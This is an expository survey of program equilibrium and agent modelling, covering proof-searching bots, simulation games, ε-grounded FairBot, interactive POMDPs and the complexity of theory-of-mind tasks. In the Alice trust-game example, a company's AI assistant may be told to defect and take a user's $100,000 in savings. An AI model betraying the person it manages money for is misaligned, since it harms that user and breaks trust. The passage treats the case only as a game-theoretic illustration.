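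Critch and colleagues' version of DupocBot tries all possible texts in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are $100^k$ texts of length k, or $10^{100}$ for k = 50. No one has proved that every method must be this slow. Buss proved only that the time must grow at least as fast as k, which confirms a claim in Gödel's letter. But if P differs from NP, no method that is always correct runs in time polynomial in k.

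If an agent publishes a proof about its own behavior, its opponents don't have to search for one. A programmer who designs an agent to cooperate under certain conditions often knows why it will, and needs to write the proof only once. Every opponent can then check the proof in time roughly proportional to its length. Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of DupocBot finish in a fraction of a second if they first try the proof of their mutual cooperation.

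The argument from Löb's theorem works for any search order, as long as the search is complete. Step 3 relies on each copy finding any proof of at most k symbols, so the program must keep the exhaustive search as a fallback. The fallback never runs if a published proof is valid. Against a defector, no proof of cooperation exists, so DupocBot has to try every text before it defects. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies with a better search method could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer.

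### Modal agents

One can predict some agents' actions without searching for proofs. Barasz and colleagues call an agent modal if a logical formula determines its action from what is provable about its opponent. The formula may refer to how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot, CooperateBot (which always cooperates) and DefectBot (which always defects) are all modal. Tennenholtz's program is not, because it depends on the text of its opponent's code and not only on how the opponent behaves.

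PrudentBot is a modal agent designed to correct a weakness of FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot even though defecting would earn more. PrudentBot cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The stronger system adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

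PrudentBot needs the additional axiom to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. But no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is a contradiction.

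The method for predicting modal agents comes from provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. It evaluates the agents' formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At level 0, every claim that something is provable counts as true. At a higher level, "X is provable" counts as true if X is true at all lower levels. The actions eventually stop changing, and the agents take these final actions. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first agent's action comes first.

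| Level | FairBot and FairBot | Unlimited CupodBot and its copy | FairBot and unlimited CupodBot | PrudentBot and CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | D, D | C, D | C, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| 2 and above | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, C |

At level 0, both agents' conditions count as true, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Two FairBots keep cooperating at level 1 because both cooperated at level 0, and two CupodBots likewise keep defecting. When FairBot meets CupodBot, neither agent's level 0 action meets the other's condition, so at level 1 FairBot switches to defecting and CupodBot to cooperating, and neither switches back.

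The calculation takes time polynomial in the total size of the formulas, including those for the simpler agents. Once "X is provable" is false at one level, it is false at all higher levels, so if the formulas contain b such claims, the actions stop changing by level b. Critch and colleagues report that a program by two members of Barasz's group is fast enough for tournaments among dozens of modal agents.

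However, the method applies only to agents whose decision rules are available as modal formulas, and it assumes unlimited proof searches. It does not determine how large the proof-length limit k must be for a real program to behave the same way. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with suitable limits on proof length. Critch and colleagues were less sure and left several cases as open problems.

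### Outcomes for programs with limited searches

Duclaux and colleagues settled some of these cases in November 2026. They used Peano Arithmetic with symbols for the two actions as the proof system, and wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines over about two months.

One open problem was what happens when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k). Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but the two programs were not perfect mirror images because they used the same proof checker. The new system's axioms treat the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

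Swapping the two bots, and swapping cooperation with defection, turns DupocBot's search for a proof that CupodBot cooperates into CupodBot's search for a proof that DupocBot defects. Either both searches succeed, then, or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect despite a proof that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail for every k, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

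Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example from the earlier paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". When k is large, this program defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The quoted statement is automatically true if the program defects, so a proof of its own defection would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

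Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. One of them pairs DupocBot(k) with a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This program's search fails against DupocBot(k), so it cooperates. But DupocBot(k) can prove that it cooperates only by proving that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails, and DupocBot(k)'s own proof must also fit within k symbols.

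A proof that a bounded search fails does not always fit within that search's own limit. For example, a program might search for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, the search therefore fails and the program defects. If a proof of that failure always fitted within the same limit, it would yield a proof that the program defects, which the search would have found.

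The nine pairings are difficult because a proof that a search fails must also rule out short proofs of a contradiction, since a contradiction would prove every statement. For any fixed n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols reaches a contradiction, since this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least $n^ε$ symbols for some constant ε above zero. It is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. DupocBot cooperates with the program in the example if its proof fits within the search limit, and defects otherwise.

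Whether the proofs fit within a length limit also matters for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that limits both of its searches to k symbols. If the necessary proofs fit, it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot, as in the unlimited case. If they do not, all of these agents defect. A larger limit for one search could replace the stronger proof system, but the result of Barasz and colleagues may not hold when both searches share the same limit.

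### Cooperation with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues then used these outcomes to study which programs players would choose. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns −1. Players choose among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, in some they always defect, and in one they both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

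In simulations where programs that earn more than average become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two of the 36 pairings among the eight programs are not yet known, and this result assumes that the necessary proofs do not fit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations reached full cooperation.

In further experiments, a program receives a probability for each of the eight possible opponents instead of seeing which one it faces. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, so a higher α makes it more cautious. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Programs are hard to tell apart if they behave alike in one version of the experiments, and if they have similar code in the other. The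 table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Required probability α | Similar behaviour is confusing | Similar code is confusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. At α = 0.8, when similar behaviour is confusing, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

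These thresholds again assume that the open proofs do not fit. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency. The numbers also depend on the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues chose. They derived the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them, so the payoffs do not account for the computation that the proof searches would require.

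## Agents that simulate each other

An agent that has its opponent's program can predict the opponent by running the program instead of searching for proofs about it. This works even for programs that are too complicated to prove much about, such as large neural networks, but every run takes time or costs money. If only one agent can simulate the other, it has to decide whether the prediction is worth that time or money. When both agents can simulate each other, each simulation may contain another, and the agents may never reach a decision.

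### Paying to learn the other player's move

In a simulation game, one player may give up a fixed amount of utility to learn the other's move before choosing its own. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) assumes that the simulation is always accurate, that the simulator plays a best response to what it learns, and that the simulated player cannot tell a simulation from the real game.

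In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. But the company may have told it to defect and take everything. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, and then trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

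| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, the company would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and both earn 0. Adding the row does not lead Alice to simulate every time. If she did, the assistant would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt the company to defect. In any equilibrium with simulation, both sides therefore randomise, and each side's probabilities make the other indifferent between its options:

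- If the assistant defects with probability d, trusting blindly earns Alice 25 − 125d and simulating earns her 18 − 25d. These are equal when d = 7/100.
- If Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly, cooperating earns the company 25 and defecting earns it 150(1 − s). These are equal when s = 5/6, so Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6.

Alice then earns 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 on average and the company earns 25, so compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Walking out is also an equilibrium if the assistant defects at least 72% of the time, because simulating would then cost Alice at least as much as she could expect to earn from it.

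For a general cost c, the same calculation gives d = c/100, while s stays at 5/6. Lowering c makes the assistant defect less often but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Her payoff is 25 − 1.25c, so this equilibrium disappears once c exceeds 20.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players in every game where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. By this they mean that both players would prefer a public commitment by the simulated player to any equilibrium of the original game. (They also assume that ties between the simulator's best replies make no difference to the other player.)

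In other games, simulation can hurt the simulated player, the simulator or both. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can only help the simulator. The simulator can lose in this game, where the row player may simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player earns more from Left whatever the row player does, so without simulation the row player plays Down and earns 2. If the row player always simulates, the column player does better with Right, because the row player then replies with Up, and the row player's payoff falls to 1. This outcome is an equilibrium even if simulation is free and voluntary.

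Simulation can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which the second protects the profits with a four-letter password. Stealing the money would raise the first person's payoff to 200, but a wrong guess leads to prison, and there are 456,976 possible passwords. Without simulation, the first person doesn't try. If simulation costs less than 100, the first person gains by simulating the second's choice of password and stealing the money. The second person expects this and refuses to start the business.

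### Solving a simulation game

The cost c represents the effort of running the simulation, not the difficulty of finding the equilibria of the resulting game. A simulation game is the original payoff table with one extra row, so solving it is no harder than solving an ordinary game of that size.

Finding equilibria is much easier if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly and the payoffs are generic, meaning they have no ties or other coincidences, as is almost certain when they are drawn at random. Kovařík and colleagues show that all the equilibria can then be found in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. In each equilibrium, either both players make a fixed choice or each randomises between exactly two options. If they randomise, the simulator chooses between simulating and one ordinary move a, and the simulated player chooses between a main move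 b and a deviation d.

Few combinations of a, b and d are possible. The move a must be the best reply to b, and b must be the simulated player's favourite among the moves to which a is the best reply. This leaves at most one pair for each of the simulator's moves. If deviating to d benefits the simulated player only when the simulator doesn't notice, d must have the highest ratio of its gain against a to its loss against a simulation. In the trust game, defecting gains the company 125 if Alice trusts it blindly and loses it 25 if she simulates it, a ratio of 5, so Alice simulates five times as often as she trusts blindly. A similar ratio determines d if the deviation is beneficial only when the simulator notices it. Each pair therefore has at most two candidates for d, and an algorithm can check them all quickly.

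Simulation is "cheap" here if its cost is below the first of a series of thresholds. Between thresholds, an equilibrium changes smoothly with the cost. In the trust game, for example, the simulator's probabilities stay fixed while the other player's probabilities change linearly. At a threshold, equilibria can appear or disappear.

A game can have exponentially many thresholds. Suppose two people want to meet at one of n cafés, and the simulator assigns each café a different value. For every set of cafés, the game has an equilibrium in which both people randomise over exactly that set. This remains an equilibrium when simulation is allowed only if simulating costs at least as much as the information is worth. With two cafés worth 1 and 2 to the simulator, the other person goes to them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The simulator earns 2/3 without simulating and would earn 4/3 by knowing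 where the other person will go, so the threshold is the difference, 2/3. Different sets of two or more cafés generally have different thresholds, so twenty cafés produce more than a million.

Without generic payoffs, simulation games can be as hard as any other game. To prove this, Kovařík and colleagues take an arbitrary game G with payoffs between 0 and 1 and make it part of a trust game. If player 1 trusts and player 2 defects, they play G. If player 1 trusts and player 2 cooperates, they earn 3 and −1, and if player 1 walks out, they earn 2 and −2. Simulation costs less than 1/3. As in Alice's case, any equilibrium with simulation includes some blind trust and some defection. The players therefore sometimes end up in G, where they must play one of its equilibria, and every equilibrium of G can occur in this way. Finding an equilibrium with simulation is thus as hard as finding an equilibrium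 of an arbitrary two-player game, which is PPAD-complete. (An equilibrium in which player 1 always walks out is easy to find.)

It is also hard to tell whether simulation is a good idea. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. They start from a result of Conitzer and Sandholm that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game G has an equilibrium that pays player 1 more than some number x. The new game lets the players vote on whether to play G:

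| Player 1's vote | Player 2's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They play G |
| No | No | Player 1 gets about x, and player 2 gets more than G could pay |
| No | Yes | Huge loss for player 1, huge gain for player 2 |
| Yes | No | Huge loss for both |

Without simulation, player 2 always does better to vote yes, so player 1 has to vote yes too, and the equilibria are those of G. If player 1 simulates, it will match player 2's vote, so player 2 votes no. The players also play rock-paper-scissors for stakes high enough that player 1 always simulates. Once the payoffs are adjusted for this, the new equilibrium gives player 1 exactly x. It is therefore at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without simulation if and only if no equilibrium of G gives player 1 more than x.

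### Learning only the probabilities

A program may use random numbers that a simulator cannot predict, such as those from a physical device. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies simulations that reveal only the probabilities of the other player's moves. In the paper's example, Alice can lend money to Bob, who submits a robot to act for him. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

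| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that partial trust is not an option. If the robot cooperates with probability q, Alice earns 120q − 100 by trusting it, which is positive if q is above 5/6. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates. One that cooperates just over 5/6 of the time earns him about 33 instead of 20, and Alice still trusts it after simulating, because she has already paid for the simulation. But her gain from trusting it is too small to cover that cost, so she never simulates, and the only equilibrium outcome is that she walks out, as in the original game.

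Partial trust gives Alice a better alternative, which she prefers to full trust if the robot cooperates less than 15/17 (about 88%) of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he doesn't let the robot's cooperation rate fall below 15/17, where Alice still profits by about 5.9 before the cost of simulation. If simulation costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits this robot with probability 92% and one that always defects with probability 8%. Alice simulates with probability 9/29 and otherwise trusts partially. On average, she earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

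This works only if the robot can't see how much Alice trusts it. If it could, it would treat her badly whenever she trusted it partially, which would remove her alternative. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, this kind of simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assume that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both. But a randomly generated password stays secret, so simulation no longer prevents the two people in the earlier example from starting a business.

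Bob can choose any probability for his robot, so this simulation game has infinitely many strategies. It can be solved as a finite game whose size is at most exponential in the size of the original. The simulator's best reply divides the possible probabilities into regions, and both players' payoffs are linear within each region, so only the corners of the regions matter. In the game without partial trust, the corners are cooperation probabilities of 0, 5/6 and 1. A game with many moves can have exponentially many corners. The exact complexity of finding an equilibrium with simulation is an open problem.

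Kovařík and colleagues also prove that it is hard to decide whether this kind of simulation helps. The proof uses a variant of the committee problem in which one must pick k people from each of two departments so that everyone picked from one gets along with everyone picked from the other. It turns this problem into a game in which simulation at cost c always adds an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 − c and 1. If a suitable selection exists, the original game already has an equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 1. If not, all its equilibria have payoffs of at most 0. Simulation therefore helps exactly when no suitable selection exists.

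The translation turns "no" instances of an NP-complete problem into "yes" instances, so by the usual definition of a reduction it proves co-NP-hardness, as in the 2023 paper. The theorem states that the problem is NP-hard, which is true in the sense that reversing the answers of a fast algorithm for it would solve the selection problem.

The 2023 result is about whether, at a given cost, there is a new equilibrium at least as good for both players as every old one. The 2024 result is about whether there is a strictly better one whenever the cost is low enough, and it also holds if "better" refers to only one player's payoff, the sum of the payoffs or the lower of the two. Both problems involve comparing a new equilibrium with all the old ones, which gives them the "for all" of co-NP. Because they also require a suitable new equilibrium to exist, they have the "there is, for all" form of the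 second level of the polynomial hierarchy and may be harder than co-NP.

### When both agents simulate

Two programs that run each other and copy the result never make a move. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with the ε-grounded FairBot. With probability ε, this program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the resulting move.

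When two of these programs play each other, each simulation has probability ε of being the last. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, including the one that plays the real game, so the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 1%, the average is 99, and fewer than one chain in 20,000 has more than 1,000 simulations. The last program in a chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

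Increasing ε shortens the chain but weakens the deterrent. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma switches to a program that defects with a small probability q. The FairBot's simulation is a separate random trial, so the FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)q. The player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and loses 3 if the FairBot defects while the player cooperates. The player therefore doesn't benefit from switching if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, that is, if ε is at most 1/3. Larger values of q don't benefit the player either under the same limit on ε. At ε = 1/3, the chain has only two simulations on average.

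Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, with the simulated game in the role of the previous round. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way. The programs do not depend on the exact text of their opponents, and they are compatible with programs that cooperate based on proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot form an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

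An ε-grounded FairBot is also easy to write. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives one in a few lines of Python, though it warns that the program may take a long time to run.

### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each program then starts 2 − 2ε simulations on average, so the expected number at depth n is $(2 − 2ε)^n$. If ε is 10%, this is above 100,000 at depth 20. The expected total number of runs, including the first, is finite only if ε is above 1/2, in which case it is 1/(2ε − 1).

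If ε is below 1/2, the process may never stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) derives this from the probability h that the process stops. A program stops if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations stop, so $h = ε + (1 − ε)h^2$. For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 if ε is 10%.

In some games, each program only needs to simulate one other player, chosen at random. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperating gives every player 1 and defecting gives only the defector 2. If each program copies the player it simulates, full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting punishes all the other players.

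Cooper and colleagues give another game in which this does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 3 defected first or was reacting to player 2.

Their solution is to fix the depth of the simulation in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many numbers, T, come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program moves without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, at each earlier step. It does this by removing numbers from the start of the sequence it passes on, which gives the simulated programs a lower T. No chain of simulations is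 deeper than T, so the programs stop with probability 1.

The number of simulations still grows quickly. With three players, a program at step T causes $4^T$ program runs, including its own, or about a million for T = 10. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite. But most of these simulations are duplicates. Only three are distinct at each step, so a program that stores and reuses the results needs only 30 for T = 10. The expected running time is then polynomial in 1/ε, provided that the rules the programs use to choose their moves are also fast.

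The simulated programs cannot tell how many steps come after theirs, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. The programs can therefore use the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can achieve any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as every player gets more than its threat point. Tennenholtz's programs achieve a similar range of payoffs, but only by comparing their texts.

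The proof must also handle programs that use private random numbers, because a simulation of such a program may differ from what the program really does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine in general whether a program's move depends on these numbers, so the simulator checks whether the program reads them and can punish it if it does.

### What simulation cannot achieve

If the programs have no shared source of random numbers, each must draw its own T. The programs still stop, but can no longer coordinate their punishments. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

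With shared randomness, both lawyers can appear exactly when a pirate defects, so no pirate gains by defecting. Without it, a pirate can gain by defecting at random. Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same in every simulation a given program runs. Each of the other two pirates then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. If both respond by hiring lawyers, the two lawyers appear together only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average, compared with 10 from cooperating. If both respond by defecting, the first pirate still earns about 10.66.

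Such coincidences make no difference if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's move. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs without shared randomness can achieve any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided those payoffs are above the threat points. One such game is the one in which player 1 can transfer payoffs between the others. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q. The other two players each detect this with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each one that does reduces player 2's payoff by 3. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

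Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. Suppose that player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double the amount. Player 2 can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 does best by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, which raises its average payoff from 2 to 2.25. If player 1 requires two independent simulations to return $4, keeping everything with probability q earns player 2 an average of $(1 − q)^2(2 + 4q)$, which is never more than 2. This works because player 2's program always returns the money without simulating anyone.

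But without shared randomness, programs that use each other only by running them cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, as long as no program runs forever as a threat. Cooper and colleagues prove this by assigning each program a step, the depth of its deepest chain of simulations. If a program defects only from step t onwards, the others can detect this only if they reach step t + 1. Let t be the last step that the first pirate's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that it defects from there on. To deter this, the second pirate's program must reach step t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. By the same argument, deterring the second pirate from defecting from step t + 1 onwards requires the first pirate's program to reach step t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria such programs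 can achieve.

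## Beliefs about the other agent's beliefs

An agent that cannot read or run the other agent's program has to predict the other's behaviour from its own observations. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the other's next move or its goal. Finding the right model can be hard even if the other agent is as simple as a finite automaton. Computing a best reply to a known automaton takes only polynomial time, but Albrecht and Stone note that learning an automaton from its behaviour is NP-complete, even approximately.

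If the other agent is also modelling the first, the first needs nested beliefs.

### Models within models

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and plans its actions to maximise expected total reward.

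In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the prize, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door that hides the tiger with probability p earns 10 − 110p points on average. After one growl from the left, opening the right door would earn an average of −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 97%, and opening the right door then earns about 6.7 on average.

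Now suppose that a second agent plays at the same time, and that the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. Growls from before the move are then worthless, so each agent needs to predict when the other will open a door. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is uncertain about both the state of the environment and the right model of the other agent. The models have levels:

- A level 0 agent treats the other's actions as noise. It might assume, for example, that each door opens with probability 0.1 in every round. Two growls from the left then make it only 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right door earns about 4.8.
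- A level 1 agent has beliefs about which level 0 agent it faces and what that agent believes. A level 0 agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is will not open a door after a single growl. A level 1 agent that knows this can be sure that the tiger stays put while it listens twice, so it can again expect to earn 6.7.
- A level 2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on.

Neither agent knows which growls the other hears. If a level 1 agent's first growl comes from the left, it assigns a 74.5% probability to the other agent having also heard a growl from the left, and 25.5% to it having heard one from the right. Each further round increases the number of beliefs the other agent might hold, and the level 1 agent must work out what the other would do under each of them.

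To predict what a model would do, an agent has to solve that model's planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent that considers M models at each level must solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs to plan at level l. With ten models per level, a level 3 agent considers ten level 2 models, each of which considers ten level 1 models, each of which considers ten level 0 models. The agent therefore has to solve 1,110 planning problems in addition to its own, and a level 6 agent has to solve more than a million.

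### What the nesting adds

Much of the difficulty arises even with a single agent. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is PSPACE-complete if the number of rounds is smaller than the number of states. The agent's next action may depend on everything it has observed, so a plan alternates between choices and chance events, much like a game with many turns. The problem is undecidable if the number of rounds is unlimited.

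Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that interactive POMDPs with finitely many levels are likewise PSPACE-hard for a finite number of rounds and undecidable for an infinite number. If the number of levels is fixed, $M^l$ is a polynomial in $M$, so nesting increases the computation by a polynomial factor but does not move the problem to a harder complexity class.

The multiplication is still a serious obstacle in practice. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) lists two difficulties that interactive POMDPs share with ordinary ones: a belief is a long list of probabilities, and the number of possible future beliefs grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Nesting makes the first difficulty worse, because the list must also cover the other agent's possible beliefs. The paper's method replaces each belief with a random sample of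 possibilities, but every sampled model of the other agent needs its own sample, so the total number of samples still grows exponentially with the nesting level. With 100 samples per level, three levels require about a million.

The exponential growth in interactive POMDPs comes from the many private beliefs that the other agent might hold at each level, not from depth alone. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, study agents that have no private observations because both can see the full state of the environment. The other agent's move then depends only on its level and the visible state, so each agent needs just one plan per level, which all higher levels can reuse. A level 3 agent solves six planning problems, including its own, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of levels and the number of rounds.

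Hoang and Low also use this as a shortcut when the agents cannot see the full state. Their agent plans under its own uncertainty but predicts the other agent's actions as if that agent could see the full state. They expect this to work well when both agents have accurate sensors.

### Teams with separate observations

Uncertainty about what another agent has seen makes planning hard even when the agents want the same thing. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) consider a team with a shared reward in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. A central planner writes a policy for every member in advance, but each member acts only on its own observations. Deciding whether some set of policies earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the best algorithms probably take doubly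 exponential time in the worst case.

The proof uses the problem of tiling a huge square grid with a few types of tile, given rules about which types may be neighbours and a required tile for the top left corner. The environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team gets 0 if the two answers could belong to the same correct tiling, and −1 if not. For example, the agents must name the same tile if they were given the same cell, and compatible tiles if their cells are adjacent.

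Neither agent knows which cell the other was given, so the team can be certain of getting 0 only if both agents follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. An agent that saw both cells could just choose two tiles that fit together. A grid with $2^{20}$ cells on each side has about a trillion cells, but the environment needs only 80 steps to reveal the two positions, and it needs to store only how the two cells are related. The planning problem therefore has a short description even though its solution may be very large.

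A team's planner has to choose all the policies together, and the value of each policy depends on the other policies in full. Interactive POMDPs avoid this difficulty because the lower levels of reasoning determine the other agent's behaviour before the agent makes its own plan.

| Planning problem with a limited number of rounds | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P |
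| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| One agent with finitely nested models of another | PSPACE-hard, and usually PSPACE-complete |
| A team of two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |

### Keeping track of who believes what

Working out other agents' beliefs can be hard even for an observer that never has to act. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others theory of mind. In a common test, children hear that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. A child passes by answering that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

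*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) measures the difficulty of such tasks using dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for describing how actions change beliefs. It represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, with links that show which worlds each agent considers possible. An agent believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. An action consists of one or more possible events, and some agents may be wrong or uncertain about which one occurred. In the story, Anne's action has two possible events: the marble moves, or nothing happens. This turns one world into two. In the real one, the marble is in the box, and in the one Sally believes in, it is still in the basket. If each hidden action doubles the number of worlds, thirty such actions turn one world into about a billion.

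Van de Pol and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given statement about beliefs is true after a given series of actions. Their reduction starts from logical formulas in which "there is" and "for all" alternate, and it turns each variable into an agent that does not know its value. "There is a value of x" becomes "agent 1 considers it possible that", and "for all values of y" becomes "agent 2 believes that". If two players take turns setting x, y and z, the first can force the formula to be true exactly when agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 believes that agent 3 considers it possible that the formula is true.

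Van de Pol and colleagues then looked for the source of the difficulty among seven quantities:

- the number of agents
- the number of basic facts
- the number of actions
- the number of possible events per action
- the size of the conditions under which events can occur
- the length of the statement
- the depth to which beliefs are nested in the statement

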